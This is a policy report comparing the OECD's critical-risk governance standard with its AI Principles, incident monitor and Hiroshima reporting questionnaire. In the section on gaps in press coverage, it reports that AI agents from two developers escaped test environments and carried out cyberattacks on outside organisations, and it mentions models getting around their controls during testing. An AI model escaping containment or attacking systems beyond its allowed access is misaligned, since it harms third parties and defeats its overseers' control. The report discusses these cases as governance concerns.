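# The OECD High Level Risk Forum and the OECD's artificial intelligence policy work compared

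## Two OECD standards: the governance of critical risks and the AI Principles

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), founded in 1961, is an intergovernmental organisation of 38 countries, most of them rich democracies. Its members use it to compare policies and agree on common standards. Two of its programmes are relevant to large-scale risks from artificial intelligence (AI). The High Level Risk Forum (the Forum) brings together officials and experts who manage major national risks such as earthquakes, pandemics and terrorist attacks. A separate AI programme maintains a set of principles for AI, an online policy observatory and several reporting tools. The Forum's founding standard is the 2014 Recommendation on the Governance of Critical Risks, and the AI programme's is the 2019 Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, better known as the AI Principles.

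A Recommendation is a legally non-binding standard adopted by the OECD Council, where the member governments sit. The OECD (2026) describes it as a political commitment that "Adherents", the governments that have signed up, are expected to do their best to carry out. Around 180 Recommendations are in force. The Council can also pass Decisions, which bind every member that does not abstain, but it chose Recommendations for both critical risks and AI. A Recommendation can set out what a government should do and commit it to periodic review, but it cannot compel a ministry to spend money or a company to change a product.

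The two programmes reach the Council through different committees. The Forum sits under the Public Governance Committee, and the Public Governance Directorate provides its staff. The Digital Policy Committee and its Working Party on AI Governance are responsible for the AI work, and the Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation supports them.

### The Forum and the 2014 Recommendation

The Forum has met since 2011, the year the OECD published *Future Global Shocks*, a report on how governments might cope with disruptive events that are unlikely or impossible to foresee. According to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on the Governance of Critical Risks* (2014), government officials, risk managers from private companies, think tanks and civil society groups take part to exchange policy practices and raise awareness. At the Forum's 13th meeting, according to the OECD, delegates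 practised horizon scanning (a systematic search for early signs of change) and discussed disinformation during crises, AI as a threat to infrastructure, and how to work with private firms to secure critical supplies.

The Forum also developed the 2014 Recommendation, which the Council adopted on 6 May. The OECD's *Tracking Progress in the Governance of Critical Risks* places the Recommendation after a series of crises, including the 2011 earthquake in Japan, the volcanic ash cloud over Europe, the H1N1 flu and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. In such crises, a disruption in one system spread to others through production and distribution networks, often across borders, and no government could manage it alone.

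The legal text defines critical risks as "threats and hazards that pose the most strategically significant risk", based on the combination of their probability and the national significance of the disruption they would cause. They may be natural or man-made. Some begin suddenly, such as earthquakes, industrial accidents and terrorist attacks. Others develop gradually, such as pandemics, or are constantly present "steady-state" risks, such as illicit trade and organised crime. The definition sets no numerical threshold, so each government has to judge for itself what counts as nationally significant.

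Five principles follow, each with detailed provisions for governments:

1. **Govern all hazards together.** A government should have one national strategy for its whole portfolio of critical risks, with a designated leader, clear roles for each ministry, and partnerships with the private sector.
2. **Anticipate and prepare.** Horizon scanning and national risk assessments should feed directly into decisions. Governments should also settle the rules for compensating losses before an emergency, as far as they can.
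3. **Raise awareness and invest in prevention.** Households and businesses need to know their exposure. Protection should combine engineering works, such as dams, with measures such as building codes and early warning, and operators of critical infrastructure should plan to keep running after a shock.
4. **Build adaptive capacity for crises.** Regular drills prepare for known hazards. Flexible resources are for the unknown ones, together with "sense making", the capacity to work out what an unfolding crisis is and how it might develop.
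5. **Be transparent, be accountable and learn.** Governments should disclose the assumptions behind their risk analyses where secrecy allows, and review what happened after each event.

All 38 OECD members have adhered, along with Kazakhstan, Morocco and Tunisia. In its second progress report, which covers 2018 to 2024 and draws largely on questionnaires that governments filled in themselves, the OECD found that most adherents had carried out most of the provisions. Many more now have a national risk assessment than in 2016, but the COVID-19 pandemic showed that these assessments had rarely led to costly investments such as stockpiles or spare production capacity. Governments had gone backwards on some points. Fewer supported public research on specific emerging risks, where past experience helps least, and fewer studied the links between different kinds of critical risk, although the OECD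 had urged more attention to both in its first progress report. Fewer carried out reviews after disasters, even though there were more disasters in this period. Most had no public body to hold officials accountable for managing critical risks, and the bodies that existed could generally issue advice or warnings but not sanctions.

The OECD is revising its standard on the governance of critical risks and took public comments on a new draft from 13 January to 14 February 2026. Its reasons for the update include the pandemic, extreme weather, hybrid threats, fragile supply chains and the growing role of digital technologies. The draft keeps the all-hazards approach and gives more attention to the supply of essential goods and to unanticipated crises. It still needed approval from the Public Governance Committee and then adoption by the Council.

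### Seven steps for risks that are new or changing

National risk assessments work best for dangers with a history. For the rest, the OECD published a supplement in 2024, the OECD's *Framework on management of emerging critical risks*. An emerging critical risk meets the 2014 definition and is also either new or a familiar risk that is evolving under new or unfamiliar conditions. The seven-step framework takes a government from the first signs of such a risk to action on it:

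1. **Identify the risk.** The government sets up a standing process for early detection. Polchar, in *Using foresight to anticipate emerging critical risks*, proposes a method for this step that starts with weak signals from sources such as patents, crowd forecasts and generative AI, and then applies structured foresight techniques.
2. **Assess it and share the findings.** Analysts estimate the risk by a consistent method and pass the results to everyone who would have to respond. Ireland's Department of Defence, for example, trains groups of experts to place each risk on a grid of impact and probability.
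3. **Assess management maturity and find the gaps.** Here the object of study is the government itself: whether it has the legal authority, knowledge, resources and structures to handle the risk.
4. **Develop recommendations and rank them.** Israel ranks risks by severity, likelihood and economic considerations.
5. **Run exercises.** Officials rehearse a scenario to check whether the gaps are real and whether the proposed remedies would work. Korea has simulated electric vehicle fires and crowd disasters.
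6. **Write flexible strategic plans.** Since nobody knows how the risk will develop, the plans need regular updates and a named party responsible for them.
7. **Carry out the recommendations.** They go into ordinary strategy, policy and budgets, with monitoring afterwards. At this point the emerging risk joins the country's normal risk management.

Exercises, the fifth step, come before the strategic plan, the sixth, so that a government can discover a mistaken assumption before it bases a plan and a budget on it.

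OECD staff turned the steps into a maturity model for comparing governments and applied it to four countries in *Managing Emerging Critical Risks*. For each step, a government falls at one of five levels. It is "nascent" if it reacts case by case, "progressing" if it has some of the measures in place, and "established" if it has all of them and has built them into its general risk management. A "leading" government also measures how well its practices work, which is the best generally possible today. A "pioneering" one looks further ahead, to new technological tools and closer work with other countries and non-government groups. The assessors looked at three dimensions: authorities and systems, knowledge and capabilities, and responsibilities and people. They used evidence from documents, an online questionnaire and interviews with officials.

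Israel came out strongest, at the leading level or higher on most aspects. Its National Emergency Management Authority merges threat assessments from many agencies into a single document, which binds every ministry once the cabinet approves it. Ministries must also plan for risks outside their explicit mandates. But Israel has had trouble providing the resources to match recommendations.

Korea reorganised its system after the Itaewon crowd disaster of 2022. A new centre uses large data sets and horizon scanning to look for unfamiliar hazards, and a committee meets twice a year to evaluate and classify them. Every six months the authorities write to agencies to ask what they have done about the recommendations. Agencies don't have to act on these letters, though some regulatory changes have followed. The OECD criticises the exercises for being only loosely tied to the foresight work, and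 the government as a whole for having no formal way of ranking recommendations.

Ireland is good at identifying risks but weaker at the later steps. The prime minister's department assesses national risks every year and the Department of Defence does so every three years, and each risk has a lead department. But the assessors found little evidence of strategic planning for emerging risks and no regular exercises to test the response to them. The centre of government also lacks the "reach" into departments to check whether they have carried out recommendations, and a risk that crosses several departments may have no clear owner.

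The American study covers only the Department of Homeland Security. The OECD found no unified process there for identifying and assessing emerging risks, and no systematic link between those assessments and strategy and budgets. Component agencies use their own methods, and no single office is responsible for comprehensive risk assessment. Recommendations advance when a risk catches leaders' attention. One official told the OECD that leaders may be reluctant to accept new responsibilities without matching resources.

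In all four countries, recognising a risk proved easier than assigning responsibility and funding for it, and exercises on emerging risks were not widespread. Four cases cannot establish how common these problems are among the 41 adherents, and the OECD presents the model as a starting point for analysis that needs to cover more countries. The model also measures how well a government runs its process, which does not directly show how the country would fare in a real emergency.

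### The AI Principles

The OECD's AI work began separately, with a foresight event in 2016. An expert group of more than 50 people from government, industry, civil society, trade unions and academia met four times between September 2018 and February 2019 to work out principles. The Council adopted the result on 22 May 2019 as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) has two parts, one on values and one on government policy.

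The five values apply to everyone with a stake in AI, especially "AI actors", the organisations and individuals that play an active role in a system's life, from design through deployment to retirement. The first value is inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. The second is that AI actors should respect human rights, democratic values and the rule of law, including fairness and privacy. The third is transparency and explainability, so that people know when they are dealing with an AI system and can challenge an output that harms them. The fourth is robustness, security and safety, so that a system works properly in normal use, under foreseeable misuse and in other adverse conditions. The fifth is accountability, which includes keeping data and decisions traceable and managing risk at every phase of the system's life.

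The policy recommendations are for governments. They should:

- invest in AI research and development;
- foster an inclusive ecosystem of data, computing power and shared knowledge;
- shape a governance and policy environment that works across borders and leaves room for experiment;
- build people's skills and prepare for changes in the labour market;
- co-operate internationally, including on technical standards and comparable indicators.

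The AI Principles are meant to promote AI as well as protect against its harms. The 2014 Recommendation has no similar promotional purpose because it deals with harmful events, such as earthquakes.

The Council has revised the text twice. In November 2023 it updated the definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that generative AI falls within it. On 3 May 2024 it added a safety provision that mechanisms should exist for people to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. It also added language on deliberate and accidental misuse and on disinformation, and it expanded the passage on risk management and moved it under accountability. The override provision is the closest the AI Principles come to addressing the concern that people could lose control of a system. However, it applies only "as appropriate" and does not specify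 how much harm is undue or who decides when to switch a system off.

AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reported that the OECD's then 36 members signed up to the Principles at their launch that year, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. Colombia and Costa Rica have since become OECD members. Saudi Arabia signed up to the Principles later, and Alriyadh Daily's *Kingdom Joins OECD Recommendation on AI, First International Standard in Field* lists it among ten adherents from outside the OECD. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) note in *Steering AI's Future* that the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations use the OECD's definition of an AI system and its description of the system's life cycle in their own rules and guidance. This is good evidence of a shared vocabulary,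 but it does not show that developers follow the five values.

The main purpose of OECD.AI, an online observatory that the OECD launched in February 2020, is to put the AI Principles into practice. It has a database of AI policies from almost 70 countries, which governments update and can use to compare approaches. Developers can use its catalogue of tools to check a system for problems such as bias or poor explainability. It also hosts an AI incident monitor. A network of outside experts, set up at the same time as the observatory, advises the OECD.

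The other support is the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which fifteen founding members, including India, Japan, the United States and the European Union, launched in 2020 to promote responsible AI. It merged with the OECD's AI work in July 2024 and kept its name. The OECD's *Future of GPAI and the GPAI Secretariat* (2024) gives the reasons as lower costs, less duplication and participation on an equal footing. Equal footing matters for countries such as India, Brazil and Singapore, which do not belong to the OECD but have the same standing in the Partnership as OECD members. The merged body began with 44 countries and has had 46 since Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026. China is in neither organisation. A plenary meets twice a year to approve the work programme and decide on new members, who must adhere to the AI Principles and pay €20,000 a year, according to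 the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. Requiring adherence gives countries outside the OECD a reason to adopt the AI Principles that the non-binding text does not provide by itself.

### The two standards compared

| | Governance of critical risks (2014) | AI Principles (2019, revised 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | Threats and hazards from any source, if their likelihood and disruption make them nationally significant | Harms from AI systems, with no minimum scale |
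| Addressee | Governments, which then involve businesses and the public | AI actors directly, and governments |
| Stage of intervention | From foresight and prevention through crisis response to recovery | From a system's design to its retirement |
| Follow-up | Report to the Council within three years of adoption, then regularly | Report to the Council within five years of the revision, then at least every ten years |

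Both standards would cover an AI failure serious enough to disrupt a whole country, but they would apply to different people at different times. Under the AI Principles, the company that built the system should have managed the risk during development and kept a means of shutting the system down. Under the 2014 Recommendation, the government should have anticipated the danger, rehearsed for it and kept essential services running. The AI Principles do not cover emergency services, crisis leadership or reconstruction. The 2014 Recommendation covers the design of critical infrastructure but not how a developer should test a general-purpose technology before release.

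The difference in scale also affects priorities. The AI Principles cover both a biased hiring tool and a system that could disable a power grid, but include no method for ranking one above the other. Ranking is the core of critical-risk work, in which governments use a national assessment to decide which few dangers deserve scarce money and attention. The drawback is that officials can leave out risks they judge unlikely or do not understand well enough to judge.

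Follow-up on both standards is slow. The next full report on the AI Principles is not due to the Council until May 2029, and the second report on critical risks covers seven years of government activity. Because AI changes quickly, the OECD relies in the meantime on more frequent sources, chiefly the incidents monitor and the Hiroshima reporting framework, a voluntary questionnaire for AI organisations that it runs for the G7.

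## The AI incidents monitor and the Hiroshima reporting framework

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) uses software to gather press reports of harm and possible harm from AI. The Hiroshima reporting framework instead uses a questionnaire, in which companies and other organisations describe their own precautions. The OECD does not verify the news stories or the substance of the questionnaire answers.

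### What counts as an AI incident

The OECD distinguishes harm that has happened from harm that could happen. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, drew on a review of more than 30 existing frameworks, standards and laws. They define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four harms:

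- injury or harm to people's health, including their mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. Near misses therefore count as hazards. Three further terms deal with severity:

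| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Serious AI incident | An incident that causes a death, serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious breach of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment |
| AI disaster | A serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may stretch or exceed its own capacity to cope |
| Serious AI hazard | An event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster |

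Perset and Aranda adapted the definition of a disaster from those of the United Nations disaster risk office and the Red Cross federation. Disruption to infrastructure must be "irreversible" to count as serious, so a long power cut that engineers eventually repair would qualify only if it also killed people or did serious harm of another kind. Governments may also grade the seriousness of the same event differently.

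### How the monitor works

The raw material comes from Event Registry, a news platform that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same happening into an "event". The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes five steps:

1. The software retrieves events that Event Registry has tagged with AI concepts, such as machine learning or facial recognition. There are about 1,000 a day.
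2. A small language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, filters out events that seem irrelevant, using a summary of each one. The larger GPT-4o then sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The same models classify each article about the event separately, and the most common label wins. If two out of three articles describe a hazard, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard.
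4. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country, the type of harm and the people affected. It uses three articles from different outlets, which the software selects by each outlet's ranking in its own country.
5. The software finds the ten existing entries whose summaries are closest to the new one, using a numerical measure called cosine similarity. The o3-mini model then decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

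The process runs every day on events that are one to four days old. Articles that appear later are likely to enter the monitor as a separate event.

The monitor, which the OECD still labels a beta version, held about 19,660 incidents and hazards on 5 December 2026, up from about 18,935 on 10 November, a gain of about 29 entries a day. The AI Incident Database, a separate project in which people review each case, grows much more slowly. Atherton (2026) reports that it added 148 incidents from the start of May to the end of July, some of which happened in earlier years. At its November rate, the OECD's monitor would add more than 2,600 entries in three months. Part of the difference is that the OECD also counts warnings about things that have not happened.

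### A foiled scam in Taiwan

One entry in the OECD's *AIM*, dated 5 December 2026, concerns an 81-year-old man in Miaoli, Taiwan. A scammer used AI-generated images to ask him for money, supposedly for a funeral. Bank staff and police recognised the images as AI-generated and intervened before he lost any money.

The software filed the case under financial services and recorded the harm as economic, the affected group as the general public and the AI system's task as content generation. It linked the case to two of the AI Principles, safety and transparency, and labelled it an incident. The accompanying explanation, also machine-written, describes the harm as "narrowly averted" but bases the label on AI's direct role in the attempt.

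Under the OECD's definitions, this was a near miss and therefore a hazard. Someone could defend the label by arguing that the deception itself harmed the man's mental health, but the explanation does not rely on that. The vote among articles in the third step does little to prevent this kind of mistake, because a model that misapplies the definition to one article will probably misapply it to the others.

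Two other entries from the same week, both dated 4 December, describe the same fall in the price of Bitcoin below $50,000 and attribute it to fears that AI could break its cryptography. The fifth step should have merged them. The hazards listed that week also include a speech by the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, and a warning about human extinction from Jaan Tallinn, an investor in the AI company Anthropic. The OECD's definition of a hazard covers such risks, but the monitor's total gives a speech the same weight as a fatal accident.

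The number of entries in the AI incidents monitor is a poor measure of how much harm AI is causing, partly because it depends on how much journalists write about AI. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. The data are more useful for seeing which problems attract attention. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) groups the reports into 14 themes and tracks how coverage shifts between subjects such as synthetic media, child safety and cyberattacks.

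### What the press does not report

The monitor can find only what journalists have published. If a developer discovers during testing that a model can get around its controls, and fixes the problem without telling anyone, the monitor will have no entry for it. This is a serious gap for frontier AI, because developers test their most capable systems internally before the public can use them.

According to an entry of 4 December, the European Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic after both companies reported that their AI agents had escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks, including on outside organisations. The case reached the press because the companies disclosed it and a regulator reacted, but news stories rarely contain the prompts, system logs or model reasoning that an investigator would need to work out the cause.

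The OECD accepts that the monitor probably covers only some incidents and hazards, and warns that entries may contain errors. One entry listed on 27 November 2026 dates a surge in South Korean data breaches to the first ten months of 2023, which looks like a mistake for 2026.

Direct reports from the people involved could fill some of the gaps. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, designed a standard form for such reports. They collected 88 possible criteria from the monitor, the AI Incident Database, the OECD's system for classifying AI and its portal on product recalls. They kept the ten criteria that appeared in at least three of these four sources and added 19 others that they considered essential, for a total of 29.

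The criteria fall into eight groups: basic information about the incident, details of the harm, people and planet, economic context, data, the AI model, the system's task and output, and other information. Only seven are mandatory:

- a title;
- a description;
- how the AI system is related to the incident;
- information about the person submitting the report;
- supporting material;
- severity, on the scale from hazard to disaster;
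- the type of harm.

The date, country, system name and developer name are all optional. This lets a victim or bystander report an incident without knowing which product was involved, but it will make repeated failures of one product harder to spot. Other optional questions cover the system's level of autonomy, any link to critical infrastructure, and the steps needed to reproduce the incident.

The form does not oblige anyone to report. Governments can use it for voluntary or mandatory schemes and can make more of the questions compulsory. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) finds that writers on AI governance generally support incident reporting, but their proposals differ and sometimes conflict in design and purpose. The OECD plans to accept open submissions to the monitor through the common framework and to add court rulings and regulatory decisions.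 It was still developing the submission process when it published its description of the method.

### From the G7 code of conduct to a questionnaire

The reporting framework is a more direct source on what happens inside companies. It grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 group of large advanced economies launched at its May 2023 summit in Japan. According to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy & Technology, the G7's digital ministers adopted a policy package in December 2023 that included a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code lists 11 actions, including identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly and authenticating content. The study also reports that the G7 committed in the Trento Declaration of March 2024 to monitoring how organisations apply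 the code, with the OECD's support.

The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer and launched it on 7 February 2025, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The first version had 39 questions, most of them open-ended. They came under seven themes, which together cover the code's 11 actions and which the current version keeps:

1. Risk identification and evaluation, including how the organisation tests its systems.
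2. Risk management and information security.
3. Transparency reporting on what the systems can and cannot do.
4. Organisational governance and incident management.
5. Content authentication and provenance, which help people recognise AI-generated material.
6. Research and investment in AI safety and in reducing risks to society.
7. Advancing human and global interests, for example by helping users understand AI.

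An organisation can take part if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the AI Principles. Chinese developers are not eligible. Bogen and colleagues also point out that 13 of the 57 countries in the G7's "Friends Group", which supports the Hiroshima process, did not qualify. The 13 include Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates.

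### What the OECD checks

The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires organisations to answer every question, attest that their answers are true to the best of their knowledge, and file again at least every 12 months. OECD staff then check that the organisation is in an eligible jurisdiction, has answered all the questions and has provided working links. They may request supporting information that stays private, but they do not assess the substance of the report. The OECD publishes each submission in full and lists the organisation under the Hiroshima process's brand. It states that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code.

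The OECD may remove an organisation from the list on four grounds:

- it is not based in an eligible jurisdiction;
- it has not completed the questionnaire for more than a year;
- it does not respond in time to a request for a further submission;
- it has acted inconsistently with its report, or has knowingly given inaccurate information.

The OECD can establish the first three from its own records and simple checks. Establishing the last requires comparing a company's report with its conduct. The rules do not assign this to anyone, so it would probably fall to journalists, researchers or whistleblowers.

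### The reports of 2025

The OECD received 25 reports in 2025. Bogen and colleagues had 24 of them by late November, and counted nine from Japan and seven from the United States. Eighteen came from organisations with at least 250 employees. The OECD defines advanced AI broadly, so the others included a South Korean preparatory school and a German consultancy with fewer than ten staff. Bogen and colleagues' appendix lists five of the large American AI developers, but not Meta, xAI or the French company Mistral AI.

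In *How are AI developers managing risks?*, Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed the early submissions for the OECD. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises the results from 20 organisations. It reports that developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they add safeguards. Many organisations used red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Most told users when AI was involved, but few had adopted technical markers such as watermarks. Several participants found that writing the report had improved communication between their technical, legal and executive staff. This suggests that reporting can be useful to a company even if few outsiders read the report.

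The reports were much less useful for comparing companies. *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025) attributed their wide variation partly to the unstructured form. Bogen and colleagues found that 13 organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of specific models, and one concentrated on models. Reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages, and a third relied heavily on links to other documents. Some leading developers gave short answers and pointed readers to material they had already published, although they had the staff to write more.

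The study's more serious criticism is that organisations gave too little evidence about their measures. Most did not clearly separate measures already in place from those they were planning or piloting. They described red teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or test scores, so readers could not judge whether the measures worked. Bogen and colleagues attribute this partly to the questions, many of which asked only whether an organisation took a particular step.

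The study also drew on interviews and 110 survey responses from people recruited through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the survey may not represent the wider AI community. Brookings receives donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all filed reports, and one contributor to the study has since joined Amazon Web Services. But the main criticisms do not depend on the survey, and anyone can check them against the published reports.

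### Version 2.0

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the Hiroshima reporting framework on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. Several questions now combine tick-boxes with written answers. Model developers, application developers and deployers can each concentrate on the questions that suit their role. The new version adds questions on AI agents and lets organisations refer to tools in the OECD's online catalogue. The OECD aimed the changes particularly at small and medium-sized firms. More than 50 organisations had promised to file by the launch.

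The list of pledges that the OECD (2026) published differs from the list of developers that filed in 2025:

| Developer | Filed in 2025 | Pledged by the launch of version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, 30 pages | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes, 60 pages | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes, 23 pages | Yes |
| Google | Yes, 28 pages | No |
| Anthropic | Yes, 10 pages | No |
| Mistral AI | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | Yes |
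| Meta | No | No |
| xAI | No | No |

A pledge is weaker evidence than a report. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* counts 31 reports filed between June and September 2026, so at least 20 of the organisations that had pledged did not file in those months. The number could be higher, because companies could also file without having pledged. The OECD's next full analysis will include reports that arrive by 15 January 2027.

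In the early results from the new format, 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents, according to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*. Twenty of these report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and 16 describe how they manage agents over a system's life. Only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools an agent can use, the data it can reach and the other systems it connects to. Assessing the model alone could miss dangers that arise only once it has access to a company's email or payments.

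These figures partly address the criticism that readers could not compare reports. Bogen and colleagues had asked for questions suited to different roles and for a mix of structured and open answers, and version 2.0 has both. But a ticked box, like the yes-or-no questions they criticised, shows only that an organisation says it has a practice, and the detail still depends on what the organisation chooses to write. They had also suggested a separate, lighter questionnaire for small organisations, to avoid lowering expectations for everyone else, but the OECD simplified the main questionnaire instead.

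Version 2.0 does much less about verification. Bogen and colleagues wanted organisations to disclose which parts of their reports outsiders had audited, who the auditors were and what they found. They also wanted more quantitative measurements. Neither is among the changes the OECD announced, and its staff still do not assess the substance of the answers. Participants in the first round strongly opposed any ranking of reports, arguing that it could penalise honesty and discourage others from joining. Stricter checks could also reduce participation, because the scheme is voluntary and companies that dislike the checks can stop filing.

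Binding rules could supply some of the missing pressure. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* reports that the French AI safety group CeSIA compared version 2.0 of the questionnaire with the European Union's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose AI. CeSIA found that 80% of the questions concern matters that the EU rules also cover, and that 58% of those, or a little under half of the whole questionnaire, align strongly or partially with the EU requirements. For the questions that align, a company can reuse evidence it has already prepared for the EU, which reduces the work of filing and makes some of the information public. The OECD would still not check whether the published answers matched that evidence.

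## How far the Forum and the AI programme have worked together

Most of the documented contact between the Forum and the AI programme has gone through the Strategic Foresight Unit, a part of the OECD Secretary-General's office that uses scenarios and forecasts to help governments plan for possible futures. The unit has organised activities with each of the two, but there is no public record of the Forum and the AI programme organising any directly with each other.

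The table lists joint activities, which two OECD offices organised together, separately from cases where one programme cited the other's work and from discussions of AI within the Forum's own field.

| Date | Contact | OECD offices responsible | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Workshop on emerging critical risks, including AI | Forum and Strategic Foresight Unit | Joint activity |
| October 2022 | Expert workshop on future risks from AI | AI Unit and Strategic Foresight Unit | Joint activity |
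| From July 2023 | Expert Group on AI Futures | OECD.AI and Strategic Foresight Unit | Joint activity |
| February 2024 | Presentation on AI at the Forum's 13th meeting | Forum | Discussion |
| December 2024 | *Mapping emerging critical risks* | Public Governance Directorate | Discussion |
| After November 2024 | *Managing Emerging Critical Risks* | Forum | Citation |

### Two workshops in 2022

The AI Unit, whose staff run OECD.AI, held a closed workshop with the Strategic Foresight Unit on 20 October 2022. The workshop was part of an OECD-wide initiative on "emerging global existential risks", meaning dangers that could threaten humanity's survival or permanently ruin its prospects. One of its aims was to inform the OECD's work on emerging critical risks, the Forum's subject.

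The OECD (2022) lists eleven outside experts and nine of its own staff as participants. The outside experts included Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, Jade Leung of OpenAI and two researchers from DeepMind. Others came from universities and policy organisations such as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. The list includes no national officials and does not link any of the OECD staff to the Forum.

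The participants agreed that future developments in AI could produce critical risks, and possibly existential ones, and that governments should pay attention to them. They thought that both narrow systems, built for particular tasks, and more general ones could be dangerous. Many of the risks would grow steadily as systems became more capable and more widely used, so governments should act before they escalated. The experts named several possible sources of such risks:

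- AI in weapons, especially cyber weapons;
- mass persuasion and manipulation;
- the loss of jobs, including well-paid ones such as programming;
- unreliable AI in critical infrastructure, such as chemical or nuclear plants;
- governments and companies that use AI to profile, manipulate or censor people;
- too much trust in flawed systems;
- a decline in the quality of online data as AI-generated text accumulates.

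The experts also expected an important milestone when developers combined large language models with reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable actions, and let the resulting systems act on the internet. Companies now sell such agents. The experts were less sure about the size of the danger, and they concluded that there was very little understanding of how significant AI risks are.

The workshop used the Forum's term without applying its test, since the summary does not estimate how probable these risks are or how significant the disruption would be nationally. The OECD describes the event as an initial discussion among experts who focus on long-term AI risks, so their agreement is not evidence of a wider consensus.

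The Forum had already discussed AI four months earlier, at a workshop on emerging critical risks that it held with the Strategic Foresight Unit in Paris on 16 and 17 June 2022. The OECD's *Risk governance* says the two wanted to find links with the unit's research on existential risks. Participants shared knowledge about the risks of AI and synthetic biology and took part in a table-top exercise, according to *Emerging Critical Risks* (2023), the agenda of a later Forum webinar.

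This workshop led towards the seven-step framework. In November 2022 the Forum ran a pilot survey in which government risk experts named the main emerging risks, said how confident they were in their assessments and judged how well their governments could cope. An official from the US Department of Homeland Security was due to present the proposal for a common framework at the webinar on 23 June 2023. The agenda also lists the Strategic Foresight Unit as a speaker but does not mention the AI Unit.

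### The Expert Group on AI Futures

Three weeks after the webinar, on 13 July 2023, the Strategic Foresight Unit and OECD.AI convened the first meeting of the Expert Group on AI Futures. The group informally advises the Working Party on AI Governance. The OECD (2023) asked the group to study possible milestones, benefits and risks in the medium to long term, including artificial general intelligence (AGI). It described AGI as AI that could exceed human intelligence across a broad range of activities. The group's co-chairs were Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, Francesca Rossi of IBM and Michael Schönstein, a German government official.

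The group began with 54 experts from at least 21 countries. According to the OECD's (2023) list of participants, seven of the eleven outside experts from the October workshop came to the first meeting. The officials who attended worked on digital policy, communications, innovation or labour. None came from a civil protection or emergency management agency, the kind of body whose staff attend the Forum.

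Members disagreed from the start about whether AGI was likely, whether it could pose an existential risk, and how much attention these questions deserved compared with AI's present effects. They agreed to cover the different views rather than force a consensus.

The group chose its ten priority risks in three stages, which the OECD describes in *Managing Emerging Critical Risks*:

1. **Literature review.** A search of about 250 sources produced 36 potential risks, 17 potential benefits and 68 possible policy actions.
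2. **Survey.** In August and September 2023, members rated each item for importance and for actionability.
3. **Discussion.** The survey results guided the choice of the ten, which members then refined, taking into account the views of people who had joined since.

The number of risks changed. The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 2 Summary* (2024) counts 43 in the survey, where members scored each one from 0 to 10 on both measures. By June 2024, the OECD gave the total as 38. Members' suggestions and the merging of similar items probably explain the differences.

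The ten priority risks were:

- increasingly sophisticated cyberattacks;
- manipulation, disinformation and fraud, with damage to democracy and social cohesion;
- races to develop and deploy AI with too little investment in safety;
- unexpected harm from systems whose objectives do not match human preferences and values;
- the concentration of power in a few companies or countries;
- incidents and disasters in critical systems;
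- invasive surveillance;
- governance that cannot keep up with changes in AI;
- weaker accountability, because people cannot explain how systems reach their results;
- worse inequality or poverty, within or between countries.

An emergency planner could easily turn the cyberattacks and the failures of critical systems into scenarios for an exercise. Development races and slow governance are harder to rehearse, because they are conditions that make other harms more likely. The selection method also differs from the Forum's. The survey included a question about how easily a government could act on a risk, which is not part of the 2014 definition. A very dangerous risk that nobody knew how to reduce could have scored badly on actionability.

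The Strategic Foresight Unit planned to add the missing probabilities through a forecasting exercise with the company Hypermind, starting in July 2024 (OECD, 2024). The exercise would cover the benefits and risks that the group had identified, and compare the estimates of AI experts with those of "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction who need not know much about AI. Such estimates could help a government place an AI risk in a national assessment, although the OECD called the exercise experimental.

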